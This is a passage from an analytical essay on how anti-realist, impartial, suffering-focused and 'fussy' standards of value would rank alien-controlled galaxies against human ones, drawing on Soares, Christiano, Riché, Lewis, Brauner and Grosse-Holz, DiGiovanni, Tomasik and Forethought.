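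Soares also warns against inferring feelings from familiar behaviour. Suppose moral worth depended on silently saying "I sneezed" after a sneeze. Dogs sneeze for the same ancestral reasons as humans, but their sneezing is no evidence that they add the silent words. He puts the probability that lots of advanced alien species are sentient at 25% to 33%, and allows a one-in-four chance that his thinking on the subject contains a huge mistake.

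Soares ranks alien control above an empty universe because he thinks evolved species probably have something in common. He expects aliens to be more likely than misaligned AIs to care about things that humans would at least vaguely recognise. This overlap could also make matters worse, because a species that cares about conscious experience is more likely to fill its galaxies with either joy or misery. Humans show that a species can be both sentient and sadistic. But Soares guesses that alien civilizations worse than an empty universe are fairly rare.

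In 2022 he put numbers on this. He imagined that a random alien species appears tomorrow and takes over everything humans could otherwise have reached, up to the cosmic horizon or the defended borders of other aliens. The species has solved its own alignment problem, so its superintelligent machines do what it wants. For comparison, he also considered humans who somehow never build superintelligence and are never overrun by aliens or alien-built AI. His numbers add up to 92 for the aliens and 73 for the humans, so the percentages below are each number divided by the total for its scenario.

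| Outcome | Definition | Aliens: odds | Aliens: % | Humans without superintelligence: odds | Humans: % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | The future achieves at least 95% of its potential value | 1 | 1 | 10 | 14 |
| Weak utopia | Falls short of that, but is at least as good as filling the region with glorious, merely human civilizations | 1 | 1 | 50 | 68 |
| Pretty good | Worse than a weak utopia, but at least as good as filling the region with lives like that of a typical, fairly happy human of 2022 | 40 | 43 | 2 | 3 |
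| Conscious "meh" | Worse than pretty good but no worse than an empty region, with a lot of conscious experience | 20 | 22 | 5 | 7 |
| Unconscious "meh" | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 25 | 27 | 5 | 7 |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty region, but well short of the worst possible | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 |

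Soares calls these numbers rough, unstable and off the cuff, and says he gives them only because words like "likely" would be even vaguer. He puts the chance of something worse than an empty universe at about 5% for aliens and 1% for humans. The difference is much larger for utopias. He gives humans an 82% chance of reaching some kind of utopia and aliens only 2%. How much this difference matters depends on how much better a utopia is than a pretty good future, which the definitions don't specify.

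Soares's figures are also less favorable than Arbital's remark that humans might come to see an alien galaxy as no less valuable than their own. The two are compatible, since Arbital describes a civilization that turns out well once humans know it better, while Soares considers one picked at random. But on his odds, civilizations like the one Arbital describes seem to be rare.

If only a quarter to a third of alien species are sentient, and conscious "meh" already accounts for 22%, then a good part of the 43% for "pretty good" apparently has to come from aliens who feel nothing. Soares more or less accepts this. He guesses that the most common kind of alien is an "unconscious brother", which has strange but wonderful goals and no inner life. He finds it plausible that humans, on reflection, would strongly prefer a universe of such creatures to an empty one, and might not much mind trading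 with unfeeling crystals if the crystals had an amazing history and made fascinating conversation.

Someone who values only welfare can't agree with this guess, and would have to move many of these futures down to unconscious "meh". The guess is also hard to reconcile with Soares's own gallery example, where the value depends on someone being there to enjoy the art.

He also doesn't think that humans should want the universe to themselves. He would rather share it with alien brethren than be alone, even though humans would then control less of it, because much of the value might come from how the two civilizations interact and from the fairness of each having a share. But he would still care who gets a particular galaxy.

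### Is this parochialism under another name?

A natural objection is that a real cosmopolitan wouldn't value an alien galaxy less for failing to match human values. According to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, the economist Robin Hanson makes a related criticism of people who worry about AI: that they treat AIs as an alien "other" and want too much control over the values that shape the future.

According to Arbital, the two sides share the same values but make different predictions. The accused alignment theorists say that they too grew up on stories about friendly aliens and mistreated robots, and would be fine with a weird intergalactic civilization of non-organic beings, but don't expect a paperclip maximizer to build one. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky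 and Soares likewise endorse one day building minds that surpass humanity. They oppose rushing to superintelligence because they expect that to leave the galaxies empty and lifeless.

This is a fair answer about paperclips, but it doesn't apply to aliens. Soares expects many alien galaxies to be full of activity, and some full of experience, yet he still ranks them far below human ones. His critic could agree with him about everything such a galaxy contains and still disagree about its worth, which would be a difference in values.

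Soares has three replies. One is that humans have no standard outside human minds to use instead. Even someone who thinks present human values are flawed has to appeal to some other value that humans hold. We would have no reason to adopt a rival value system carved into the heavens, or one that a pile of sand happened to spell out in Morse code. For an anti-realist this is correct, but it concerns only the source of the values, not their scope. A xenophobe could use the same argument, since xenophobia is also found in human brains.

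Another reply is that cosmopolitanism was never supposed to mean indifference, as the Fuzzies and the Blight show. This answers a critic who wants to average over all value systems, but not one who wants to count every being's welfare equally, whatever its species. By that standard, the Fuzzies still deserve protection and the Blight still has nothing admirable about it, but there is no reason to rate the ant-queen lower because her pleasures aren't like ours. Soares's explanation of "better" also includes a proviso that cosmopolitan values "also give fair fractions to the human-originated styles of Fun". This gives those styles special weight because they are ours, although Williams would probably have thought that entirely reasonable.

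The remaining reply is that cosmopolitan value is complicated, so values that developed independently will probably miss much of it. Soares's low ranking of alien control depends mainly on this claim, which is only as strong as his guess about how demanding human values would be after reflection. The claim also makes the original worry more pressing. Carlsmith finds parts of Hanson's critique implausible but thinks it points to a real discomfort, which should deepen once we add the fragility of value. If small differences in values ruin the future, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to control other people's values very tightly.

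So the charge fails against the claim that alien galaxies can be valuable for their own sake, and partly succeeds against the claim that they are worth far less than human ones. Soares may be right about this difference in value, but cosmopolitanism doesn't require it.

It is also unclear whether all humans share this value. Bensinger predicts that a process that extrapolated his own reflective values would reach the same ultimate answers as one that started from all humans. He expects that he would want to take everyone else into account, and that the resources of the cosmos would satisfy his selfish desires almost immediately. Perhaps most people are like that. But one of Soares's readers claimed to be a human-centric "carbon chauvinist" and asked why selfish desires should matter less than broad ones. If this person still felt the same after reflection, an anti-realist couldn't say that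 they had overlooked something. Cosmopolitan concern would then be a value that many humans hold, but not one that belongs to humanity as a whole.

### Would the recipients be grateful?

Caring about aliens from a distance is fairly easy. In 2023 Christiano and Soares argued about how an agent with the same concern would treat creatures in its power, starting with AI. Christiano thought that an AI which had taken over the world might care very slightly about what humans want, and that a trillionth of its resources could be enough to let them carry on. He pointed out that humans care a little about weaker creatures, and said that we care a bit about the actual cows getting what they actually want, rather than merely liking to have cows around.

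Soares agreed that a trillionth might be enough if the AI spent it in exactly the right way. But he doubted that humans have the concern Christiano described. He might pay five dollars to give all the fish in the world what they want, but not if the same five dollars could satisfy them in a way that eventually led them to "ascend" and learn about friendship. Similarly, he guessed that if humans met a young alien species, they would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than grant its wishes or leave it to mature by itself.

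He also thought that "satisfying a creature's preferences" could mean too many things. A benefactor who simply granted wishes might leave only the most careful wishers alive and well. It also isn't obvious what the benefactor should do for a baby, or whether it should let the baby grow up.

Christiano replied that ordinary kindness isn't so delicate. He imagined a weaker species debating what will happen when humans arrive. One member hopes the humans will let them get on with their lives using a tiny share of the universe. Another predicts the humans will have strong opinions about how the creatures' society should look, and will transform it into something as bad as death. Christiano thought some utilitarians might do this, but most people would ask the creatures, learn that they hated the plan, and try something else.

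Soares worried that because the creatures' preferences aren't very consistent, they might endorse every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected if they had thought it all through at the start. Another participant suggested that a benefactor who feared this could leave the aliens alone. The same participant said that doing right by someone means doing what that person would mean by the phrase, which includes respecting how they choose to reflect.

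The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explores a similar problem by supposing that ants had managed to align humans with their interests. He writes imagined memoirs by humans who serve ants in different ways, and concludes that no version seems completely satisfactory from the ants' point of view. This supports Soares's suspicion that pleasing a very different creature is hard. The difficulty matters less to someone who only wants to avoid harming the creature, since leaving an anthill alone is easy.

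Other participants doubted that kindness to existing creatures would survive reflection. Oliver Habryka expected that he would come to care about whichever possible minds seemed best, with no special consideration for those already alive. Another commenter liked chickens and loathed factory farming, but wouldn't mind a future without chickens. Christiano answered that this was now a claim about what humans would want after long thought, and he didn't believe they would give up nearly all their kindness to existing beings. Neither side had much evidence. Soares moved slightly towards thinking that an AI might keep humans and warp them instead of killing them. But in *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another supplement to their book, he and Yudkowsky still call it overwhelmingly more likely that AI would kill everyone.

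The charge of parochialism is harder to answer here than it was for the distant galaxy. Soares cares about a very wide range of beings, including fish and ant-queens, but what he wants for them is partly a human ideal, which he would apparently prefer to what they would have chosen for themselves. (He says elsewhere that he is unsure whether guiding a young alien species would be good.) Christiano's kindness leaves more of the choice to the recipients. The difference between the two attitudes can't affect how we treat aliens beyond our reach, but it can affect how we judge their success. Someone with Christiano's attitude has a reason to be glad whenever the aliens get what they want, while on Soares's view their success counts for much less if what they want doesn't appeal to humans.

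## The view that alien lives count as much as human ones

Christiano would be glad to see a weaker species get what it wanted, even if he would never have wanted the same thing. On impartial views, this attitude becomes a general rule, and aliens in a distant galaxy count just as much as people in a distant country.

Impartial views differ on what makes a world better. On some views, a world is better the more its inhabitants get what they want, while on others it is better the more happiness and the less suffering it contains. An anti-realist can hold either kind of view, because each describes something a human might care about.

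### Riché's symmetry argument

Maxime Riché studies what alien civilizations imply for longtermists, who give great weight to the very distant future. A reader of his post *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring upwards* asked whether his approach meant that AI alignment shouldn't be defined in terms of human values. Riché replied that the post was about impartial longtermists. If moral realism is true, impartiality means something like looking for the best values to pursue. If it's false, he thinks an impartial person's values are "kind of symmetrical with aliens". To be impartial, someone who values some things only because humans value them should also value other things only because aliens do.

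The argument seems to run as follows:

1. A human, H, values music, and only because humans value it.
2. H is impartial, so nothing matters more to H just because it involves humans rather than another species.
3. So H's reason for valuing music can't be that humans in particular value it. It must be that some beings value it.
4. Aliens value their crystal lattice.
5. So H has the same reason to value the lattice.

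Someone loyal to humanity, like Williams's resisters, will reject premise 2. But even an impartial person can reject premise 1, since the word "because" is ambiguous. It can introduce either the source of H's value (a mind, as every anti-realist agrees) or H's reason for holding it. Riché needs it to introduce H's reason. If we ask a woman who hates cruelty what is wrong with it, she will talk about the victim rather than the fact that humans dislike cruelty, even though that fact may explain why she dislikes it.

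### Lewis on "what we value"

The philosopher David Lewis's form of subjectivism helps to separate these senses. *Dispositional theories of value* (1989, reprinted 1999) proposes that to be a value is to be something we would be inclined to value under ideal conditions. Lewis saw that this raises the questions of who "we" are and what would have been valuable if we had been disposed to value other things. He thought his theory didn't quite imply that those other things would have been values, "but it comes too close for comfort."

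"What we value" is ambiguous in the same way as "the local food". When a woman from Naples who says she loves the local food visits Osaka, she may look for pizza or order whatever people there eat.

On a fixed reading, "what we value" refers to the things humans actually value, such as friendship, knowledge and freedom from pain. The list stays the same when we turn to another species, so H's standard is

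V<sub>H</sub>(w) = the amount of friendship, knowledge and so on in w.

On a shifting reading, the phrase refers to whatever the valuer in question happens to value. H's standard is then

V<sub>H</sub>(w) = s<sub>1</sub>(w) + s<sub>2</sub>(w) + … + s<sub>n</sub>(w),

where s<sub>i</sub>(w) is how far being number i gets what it values in w.

Both functions are human standards, and neither refers to species. The fixed one gives a friendship between two aliens the same weight as a friendship between two humans. So a person can be perfectly impartial and still see no value in the lattice. This is the main weakness of Riché's argument, which shows only that *if* H values things in the shifting way, H shouldn't do so only for humans.

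People do seem to value some things in the shifting way. Suppose humans had evolved to love the taste of chalk and hate chocolate. Chalk would then have made a good birthday present. But suppose they had evolved to enjoy hearing children scream. Most of us, judging that world by our actual values, would still think it terrible to torture children. We value satisfying tastes because people have them, but our objection to cruelty doesn't depend on how many people share it. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, gives an example against Lewis that is somewhat like the chalk case. A person may care a lot about having very clean and neat surroundings but doubt that this is of great value. Someone who sees her own tidiness that way has little reason to rank it above a similar preference in an alien.

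Counting aliens such as the builders of the lattice among "us", in order to include their values, would worsen a problem that dispositional theories of value already have with humans. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes this problem, which arises because humans may not all be disposed to value the same things. If a value has to appeal to everybody, there may be no values. If it doesn't, different things may be values for different people.

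Smith (1989) argues in *Dispositional Theories of Value* that what is right depends on desires all rational creatures would share if they reasoned well. If he were right, the problem would disappear. One of these shared principles might be that relieving someone's pain is desirable if you can do it, other things being equal. Smith concedes that if no such principles are valid, judgments of rightness as he analyses them are all strictly false. An anti-realist can still adopt the principle about pain as their own, but can't count on aliens to agree.

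Letting the meaning of "good" vary with the speaker also gives a human no reason to care about what an alien values. According to Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, Lewis held that what a person correctly calls good depends on that person's attitudes. An alien may therefore be correct to call the lattice good while a human is correct to deny it, just as two people in different cities can both be right about whether it's raining "here". Lewis himself disliked impartiality, and Nolan quotes his complaint that even an ethics limited to our own world is a "betrayal of our particular affections".

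So H needs an extra preference that beings get what they value, whatever it is. Anti-realism permits this preference but doesn't imply it. Whether to adopt it depends partly on what it commits us to.

### Hard cases for counting preferences

Suppose a species has evolved to want only paperclips, and has turned its galaxy into them. If preferences are all that matters, this is a very good outcome. Paperclips needn't be valuable in themselves for it to be good that these creatures have them, much as you might buy a rare stamp for a friend whose hobby bores you. But you probably buy the stamp because your friend will enjoy it. If the paperclip species feels nothing, or dies out once its machines are running, we can value the outcome for its sake only if we care about the mere fact that its preference was satisfied.

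In 2018 Christiano wrote a post asking when it would be good to hand the universe to an AI that doesn't share human preferences. One commenter replied that a paperclip maximizer wouldn't be so bad, since it would flourish, and its flourishing was probably worth only a little less than that of our distant descendants. Christiano said he had encountered this view only a few times, and he thought most people would much prefer a universe full of diverse conscious beings having fun. In the post itself, he compared AIs to corporations as well as to children, and imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through space in pursuit of something like profit. He thought it was far from obvious that this would be worth anything.

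Riché's own calculations also leave paperclips out. They give a future run by aligned AI a value of 1 and a future run by misaligned AI a value of 0, which he calls a middle-ground assumption. In a comment elsewhere, Riché says he treats humanity and an alien civilization as equivalent in expectation if we can't predict how they differ, because he sees both as draws from the same distribution. Misaligned AIs don't come from that distribution. This may be a good reason to expect different results from AIs and aliens, but it is separate from the symmetry argument. If things matter because someone values them, it shouldn't matter whether the valuer evolved or was built. To exclude the AI, Riché would have to say that it doesn't really value anything, perhaps because it lacks the feelings that the evolved paperclip species might have.

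A species of sadists is harder to accept. Suppose 101 sadists each want the same captive to suffer, and the captive's wish not to suffer is 100 times as strong as any one sadist's wish. If everyone's wishes are added up, the total favours torture. Soares would refuse to count the sadists' wishes, since for him cosmopolitanism never meant indifference between values, but someone who counts preferences needs a reason to exclude the sadists'.

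One possible repair is to count only self-regarding preferences, a category from Brauner and Grosse-Holz's *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. These depend on how a state of affairs is expected to affect whoever holds them. Other-regarding preferences don't, and they can be kind, cruel or merely aesthetic. But the rule would still count some cruel preferences, because a sadist who enjoys watching suffering has a self-regarding wish to watch it. It would also exclude the aliens' wish that their lattice outlast them and everyone's wish that strangers be happy. A simpler repair is to give no weight to the desire to hurt. This works, but only because H has applied a fixed standard, that suffering is bad even if a whole species values it.

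Suppose that an engineer can make **easily satisfied beings**. Each wants a single pebble to exist, and it has one. If creating and satisfying a being requires c units of resources, R units are enough for R/c satisfied beings. The best use of a galaxy is then to make as many as possible of the beings with the lowest c. If a human or an alien with ordinary ambitions requires a million times as many resources as a pebble-lover and counts the same, pebble-lovers should replace both civilizations.

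We might avoid this by saying that it's good to satisfy the wishes of beings who exist anyway, but not to create a new wish in order to satisfy it. On that view, only frustrated wishes affect the total, and they lower it. The pebble-lovers would no longer add anything, but neither would a thriving alien civilization. Its galaxy would score no better than an empty one, and worse if anyone in it was disappointed. We could instead give weaker or simpler wishes less weight, but we would need a way to compare them.

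### How strong is an alien's wish?

When economists infer a utility function from someone's choices, the scale is arbitrary. If u describes the choices correctly, so does a × u + b for any positive a and any b, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. This makes no difference while we study one person, but it matters a great deal when we add two together. Suppose a human and an alien have to share a star system:

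| | Human | Alien | Total | Alien's scale × 10 | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a park | 10 | 2 | 12 | 20 | 30 |
| Build a lattice | 4 | 5 | 9 | 50 | 54 |

The alien would make exactly the same choices on either scale, yet the park wins on one and the lattice on the other.

We can roughly compare how well off different humans are because we are so alike. Two people with broken legs have similar nerves and react in similar ways, so we assume that they feel about equally bad. With aliens, we could set each being's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1, but then a creature that only has mild feelings would get as much weight as one capable of agony. We could ask how much each would pay to get what it wants, but that only compares one of its wishes with its others, and rich species could pay more. We would also have to decide how many beings a single mind that spans a galaxy should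 count as.

The difficulty remains if we count experience. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest weighting the welfare of different animals by how conscious they are, or how likely they are to be conscious, with neuron counts as one possible proxy. They modelled a future in which a civilization much like ours settles space and takes animals along. The future came out good on balance when they weighted animals by neuron count, but bad when they used the square root of the neuron count. An animal with a ten-thousandth as many neurons as a human counts for 1/10,000 of a human by the first method and 1/100 by the second, so the square root gives much more weight to the suffering of small wild animals. They have little confidence in several of the model's other assumptions. Since the choice of formula can reverse the result even for animals, whose brains we can dissect, it could certainly do so for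 aliens, who may have no neurons.

An anti-realist thinks there is no correct exchange rate between human and alien lives. H can learn how an alien mind works, but how much weight to give it depends partly on H's own values. So two people could both be sincerely impartial and still disagree about whether the park or the lattice is better.

### Counting experience

Someone who counts experience applies the same fixed standard to humans and aliens, that happiness is good and suffering is bad. This standard covers aliens without a symmetry argument, and it explains why a galaxy of paperclips with nobody to enjoy them seems worthless. But some hard cases remain. The sadists' pleasure still counts for something, and if simple bliss takes few resources to produce, the best galaxy may consist of tiny ecstatic minds that think about very little.

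The main task for this view is to estimate how much happiness and suffering a space-settling civilization would produce. Brauner and Grosse-Holz offer a general reason for optimism. They assume that such a civilization will have powerful tools, so a great deal depends on what it wants. Its preferences could be *parallel* to the ones we would have after reflection, meaning that it wants what we want. They could be *anti-parallel*, meaning that it values exactly what we disvalue. Or they could be *orthogonal*, meaning that it cares about things we are indifferent to and is indifferent to what we care about. A paperclip maximizer, for example, has no particular aversion to flourishing life. There are so many possible things to want that a civilization that doesn't share our preferences is much more likely to have orthogonal ones than anti-parallel ones.

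If this is right, what powerful agents do on purpose will mostly be good or neutral by our standards, and the harm will come mostly from side effects, which can be enormous. The people who built factory farms wanted meat and were indifferent to the animals' suffering. A space-settling civilization might similarly create huge numbers of sentient minds as tools. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect minds designed for happiness to contain far more welfare per unit of resources than tools do. They therefore think the net value of the good futures will exceed the net disvalue of the bad ones, even if most futures aren't good.

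They are less optimistic about aliens. Our reflective preferences probably depend to some extent on human culture and the human brain, so they expect aliens to overlap with us less. (Several people who read a draft thought their own reflective preferences wouldn't depend on anything specifically human.) To show what follows, they let V<sub>h</sub> and D<sub>h</sub> be the value and disvalue that a human civilization would create. An alien civilization has a worse ratio of value to disvalue by a factor r, and creates a smaller total of the two by a factor a, where both factors lie between 0 and 1. If q = V<sub>h</sub>/D<sub>h</sub>, the net value of the alien civilization is

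a × (V<sub>h</sub> + D<sub>h</sub>) × (rq − 1)/(rq + 1).

This is positive only if rq is greater than 1. Suppose humans would create 80 units of value and 20 of disvalue, so that q is 4 and the net value is 60. If r and a are both one half, the aliens create about 33 units of value and 17 of disvalue. Their net value is about 17, which is much worse than the human result but better than an empty galaxy. If r falls to 0.2, their net value is about −6, and an empty galaxy would be better.

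*The Convergent Path to the Stars*, another post in Riché's series, gives reasons to think r could be close to 1. Only certain kinds of species, societies and organisations are likely to win the long series of competitions that ends in settling space, which may make the winners fairly similar. The post starts by assuming that humanity is typical. It argues that only strong evidence that we are abnormal should move us far from that assumption, because we can predict so little about what any civilization will eventually produce. The post doesn't review opposing arguments, and two species could win the same competitions but treat the losers very differently.

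### DiGiovanni's suffering-focused reply

Anthony DiGiovanni disputes both the values and the predictions behind Brauner and Grosse-Holz's optimism. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering. DiGiovanni points out that a world with a very large number of people in torment would then be better than one where everyone is very happy and nobody suffers, as long as the first world also had enough people whose lives were barely worth living. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. He thinks it's at least as reasonable to hold that no amount of happiness can make up for sufficiently intense suffering. On this view, a galaxy where trillions of aliens thrive and a few thousand are in agony may be worse than an empty one. He accepts that every position on this question has conclusions that are hard to believe, and asks only that people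 take suffering-focused positions seriously.

An anti-realist has to settle this by asking which conclusion they could accept after reflection. Someone who then agrees with DiGiovanni will be pessimistic about most alien galaxies, and about most human ones too.

DiGiovanni's other arguments require less agreement about values. Many people think that value is complex and requires several things, such as happiness, knowledge and real relationships. Suffering seems much simpler. He cites the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who thinks that a world of intense mindless pleasure may be good but not very good, whereas a world of intense physical pain would be very bad. A civilization with orthogonal preferences could easily miss most of what is good and still produce a lot of what is bad. This is a problem for anyone with complex values, but not for someone who thinks mindless bliss is as good as agony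 is bad.

DiGiovanni also warns against trusting a species' own judgment of whether its life is good. A species that thought life wasn't worth the suffering would be less likely to survive and spread, so any aliens who reach us will probably tell us that life is good, even if it isn't. Brauner and Grosse-Holz admit that humans' reports of contentment are only moderate evidence that their lives are good. They also suggest that evolution may make pain more intense than pleasure, because a single injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal can improve them as much. That pressure should affect evolved aliens as much as it affected us, but it needn't affect designed minds.

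The two sides also disagree about whether civilizations would relieve more suffering than they create. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that there is a 20% chance the universe already contains things we would care about, and that in this case a quarter of altruistic resources would go toward relieving what is bad. If future agents devote 40 times as many resources to altruism as to deliberate harm, they would then relieve about twice as much disvalue as they create. DiGiovanni thinks the ratio is at most 10 to 1, partly because attempts to help often involve creating more life. At 10 to 1, they would create about twice as much disvalue as they relieve. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call their numbers wild guesses, and DiGiovanni's estimate isn't obviously more reliable.

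### Would humans or aliens be more humane?

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) considers only suffering, not happiness. He thinks there is roughly a 70% chance that human settlement of space would cause more suffering than it prevented. The settlers might spread wild animals to other planets, simulate them in vast numbers, or run programs that suffer. Life on a planet uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, so a civilization that captured much more could run vastly more minds, and would probably multiply suffering even if it meant well.

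Tomasik still thinks humans are probably more empathetic than the average civilization. One reason is that humans seem much more empathetic than the average animal on Earth, probably because of parental feeling and trade. But he notes that any species capable of advanced technology might need some of the same traits. The other reason is that we naturally agree more with our own society's morals than with those of a random other society. This is true, but it isn't evidence that aliens would cause more suffering.

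For the sake of argument, he supposes that humane human settlers would create suffering worth −0.5, and aliens −1. If humans stay at home and aliens come later with probability P, the expected result is −P, so it's better for humans to go if P is above 0.5. But humane values might lose control of Earth's settlers to a rogue AI or to competition. If this happens half the time and the result is then as bad as with aliens, the expected value of going is

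½ × (−1) + ½ × (−0.5) = −0.75,

and P has to be above 0.75. Tomasik found it hard to be that confident that aliens would come, although Riché estimates that other civilizations would recover at least 84% of the resources humanity would have used. On Tomasik's made-up numbers, that would be just enough to favour the humans.

He also explains why an alien future might contain less suffering than a human one. Human descendants would probably build and simulate minds like their own, which are the minds most likely to feel what we recognise as suffering. An alien civilization might be less compassionate but run on machinery that feels nothing we would call pain.

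DiGiovanni finds the evidence inconclusive. Humans have extended concern from their tribes to strangers and partly to animals, but they have also committed genocides and built factory farms. If impartial concern is a by-product of cooperation and rational reflection, aliens probably have about as much of it as we do. If it depends on chance developments in a few human cultures, they may have much less.

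### Why experience depends on aims

Even if experience is what counts, knowing that the aliens are conscious may not be enough to tell us how to value a universe they shape. In his 2018 post, Christiano distinguished the claim that we should care about an AI's welfare from the claim that we should be happy with whatever the AI chooses to do. Compassionate people may move from the first claim to the second, but the second doesn't follow, because a being that deserves kindness may still do something worthless with a galaxy.

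In the comments, someone suggested that the important work was to understand consciousness, so that we could estimate how much good and bad experience each possible future would contain. Christiano answered that an AI's preferences seemed far more important than its experiences. Even if an AI wanted many copies of some object that happened to be conscious and to enjoy itself, he thought we still probably wouldn't get a significant amount of valuable experience, "because no one is optimizing for it".

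A rough calculation shows why. Suppose an alien civilization spends 1% of its resources on minds that can feel but are built purely to do a job, and these minds happen to have a thousandth of the happiness that the same resources could have produced. The galaxy then contains 0.01 × 0.001, or one hundred-thousandth, of the happiness it could have held. A civilization that cares only a little about happiness, and spends 1% of its resources producing as much of it as possible, gets a thousand times more. These numbers are invented, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz also suspect that the gap could be several orders of magnitude. They point out that the human brain uses only about 20% of the body's energy, and that only a fraction of this goes to conscious experience, and even less to its best moments.

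The same reasoning applies to suffering. A few sadists could deliberately cause far more suffering per unit of resources than a careless civilization causes by accident. Carelessness could still cause more suffering in total if it is common enough, as it seems to be on Earth.

The commenter who had asked about consciousness objected that no single agent may control the future, and that competition and evolution might fill it with creatures whose preferences are muddled but whose experiences are valuable. Christiano's point also seems weaker for evolved aliens than for the AIs he was discussing. Animals that feel pleasure usually seek it, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect powerful agents to look after their own welfare whatever else they want. So a species that enjoys its life aims at happiness, at least its own. But its members might occupy only a tiny part of what it builds. If they use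 one star for themselves and the rest of the galaxy for the lattice, a human who cares only about experience has to ask whether the aliens want anyone else to be happy.

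## Easygoing and fussy standards of value

Suppose an alien galaxy contains a thousandth of the happiness it could have held. One person may find this wonderful, because it still amounts to an immense number of happy lives. Another may think the aliens have wasted nearly everything. The two agree about what the galaxy contains and that happiness is good, but they disagree about how close the galaxy comes to the best it could have been. Soares's odds for alien futures don't resolve this disagreement, because he didn't specify how much better a utopia is than a "pretty good" future.

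The fullest treatment of this disagreement is Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, which Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill wrote in August 2025. "Eutopia" is their word for a very good future that needn't be perfect. The essay is mostly about futures humanity might create. It mentions aliens only a few times, but some of the main conclusions depend on them.

### Measuring value with gambles

Forethought uses gambles to define how much better one future is than another. Near-term extinction gets a value of 0. A best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go for humanity, gets a value of 1. To find the value of some other future F, we look for the probability p at which these two prospects are equally good:

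- F for certain;
- a gamble with probability p of a best feasible future and probability 1 − p of extinction.

The value of F is then p. A future worth more than 0.5 is "mostly-great", and one worth more than 0.9 is "near-best", also called a eutopia.

The essay's main test case is a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and there is very little suffering among animals or machines. Suppose H finds this future exactly as good as a gamble with an 80% chance of a best feasible future and a 20% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth 0 and a best feasible future is worth 1, common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 to H, which makes it mostly-great but not near-best. If J is indifferent when the chance of a best feasible future is only 1 in 10,000, common-sense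 utopia is worth 0.0001 to J. For J, the step from common-sense utopia to a best feasible future is then worth 9,999 times as much as the step from extinction to common-sense utopia.

The method works only for people whose rankings meet certain conditions. For instance, they must be able to compare any two prospects, and if they rank A above B and B above C, they must rank A above C. Forethought accepts that some reasonable moral views don't meet these conditions. It also separates the question of which prospect is better from the question of what to do, since J might consider it very wrong to gamble with other people's lives.

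H has an easygoing standard, by which a wide range of futures come close in value to the best achievable one. By J's fussy standard, only a narrow range do. Forethought defines fussiness more exactly by considering how the future might go if humanity survived and nobody tried harder than people do today to bring about the very best outcomes. A standard is fussy if mostly-great futures would then be very unlikely (say, a probability below 1%).

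We can use the same method on an alien galaxy by replacing extinction with an empty galaxy, and the best feasible future with a galaxy used as well as H's values allow. If H thinks the alien galaxy is as good as a 20% chance of the ideal galaxy and an 80% chance of the empty one, then the alien galaxy is worth 0.2, which is the exchange rate missing from Soares's table.

Someone can be easygoing about scale, and think that one happy solar system is nearly as good as a billion happy galaxies. They can also be easygoing about kind, and think that very different ways of life are nearly as good as each other. The essay describes an "easygoing liberal" who wants people to live as they wish and isn't too bothered about what they choose. This attitude is easy to extend to aliens. Being easygoing about scale gives much less support to valuing alien lives, and may even weaken the case for it, since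 someone who thinks there are already enough happy lives has little reason to care about another galaxy of them.

### Value as a product of factors

Forethought's first argument for fussiness is that a single flaw can ruin an otherwise excellent future. A civilization might fill space with "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss but have no autonomy and never grow. If a good life also requires friendship, knowledge and achievement, this future lacks almost everything of value. But if only experience counts, a civilization full of friends and scholars has wasted resources that could have supported happiness machines. There are similar disputes about how many people there should be, what rights digital minds should have, and who should get the resources of space. Often no option is acceptable on every reasonable view, and the inhabitants may be content even if they choose wrongly.

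The essay models this by scoring a future on N factors, each from 0 to 1, and multiplying the scores to get the future's value. Scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02 because of the 0.03.

Now suppose that each score is an independent random draw, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely. Each factor averages ½, so the expected product is (½)<sup>N</sup>. With five factors this is 1/32, or about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures have a product below 0.034. The best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile, has a product of about 0.64. If we rescale so that this future is worth 1, the expected value is about 0.05 and about six futures in a thousand are mostly-great, so the standard counts as fussy.

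If H averages the five scores instead of multiplying them, a typical future is worth about 0.55 on the same scale, and well over half of all futures are mostly-great. H's choice between multiplying and averaging is therefore close to a choice between a fussy standard and an easygoing one. Forethought defends multiplication partly by analogy with individual lives. Someone whose life is going well in every way except for severe depression may be closer in wellbeing to an average person than to the most fortunate. Multiplication is plausible for depression, which spoils the enjoyment of everything else, but less plausible for a flaw such as a lack of diversity.

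Multiplying is harshest on aliens when they score zero on any factor, because the whole product is then zero. Soares's "unconscious brothers", who have wonderful goals but no inner life, would be worth nothing if experience were one of the factors. Under the averaging rule, they could still score 0.8.

The expected product also depends on the factors being independent. If all five scores rose and fell together, it would be 1/6, more than five times as high. A civilization that reflects carefully might do well on every factor at once, but for aliens this would help only if reflection led them towards things humans value.

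### Linear views and the galaxies we leave alone

Under a linear standard, value grows in proportion to the resources used well, without limit, so twice as many galaxies used equally well are twice as good. Forethought estimates that the affectable universe, the part that a civilization starting from Earth could reach, contains 20 billion galaxies. An ideal society that filled the Milky Way and went no further would achieve only one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future.

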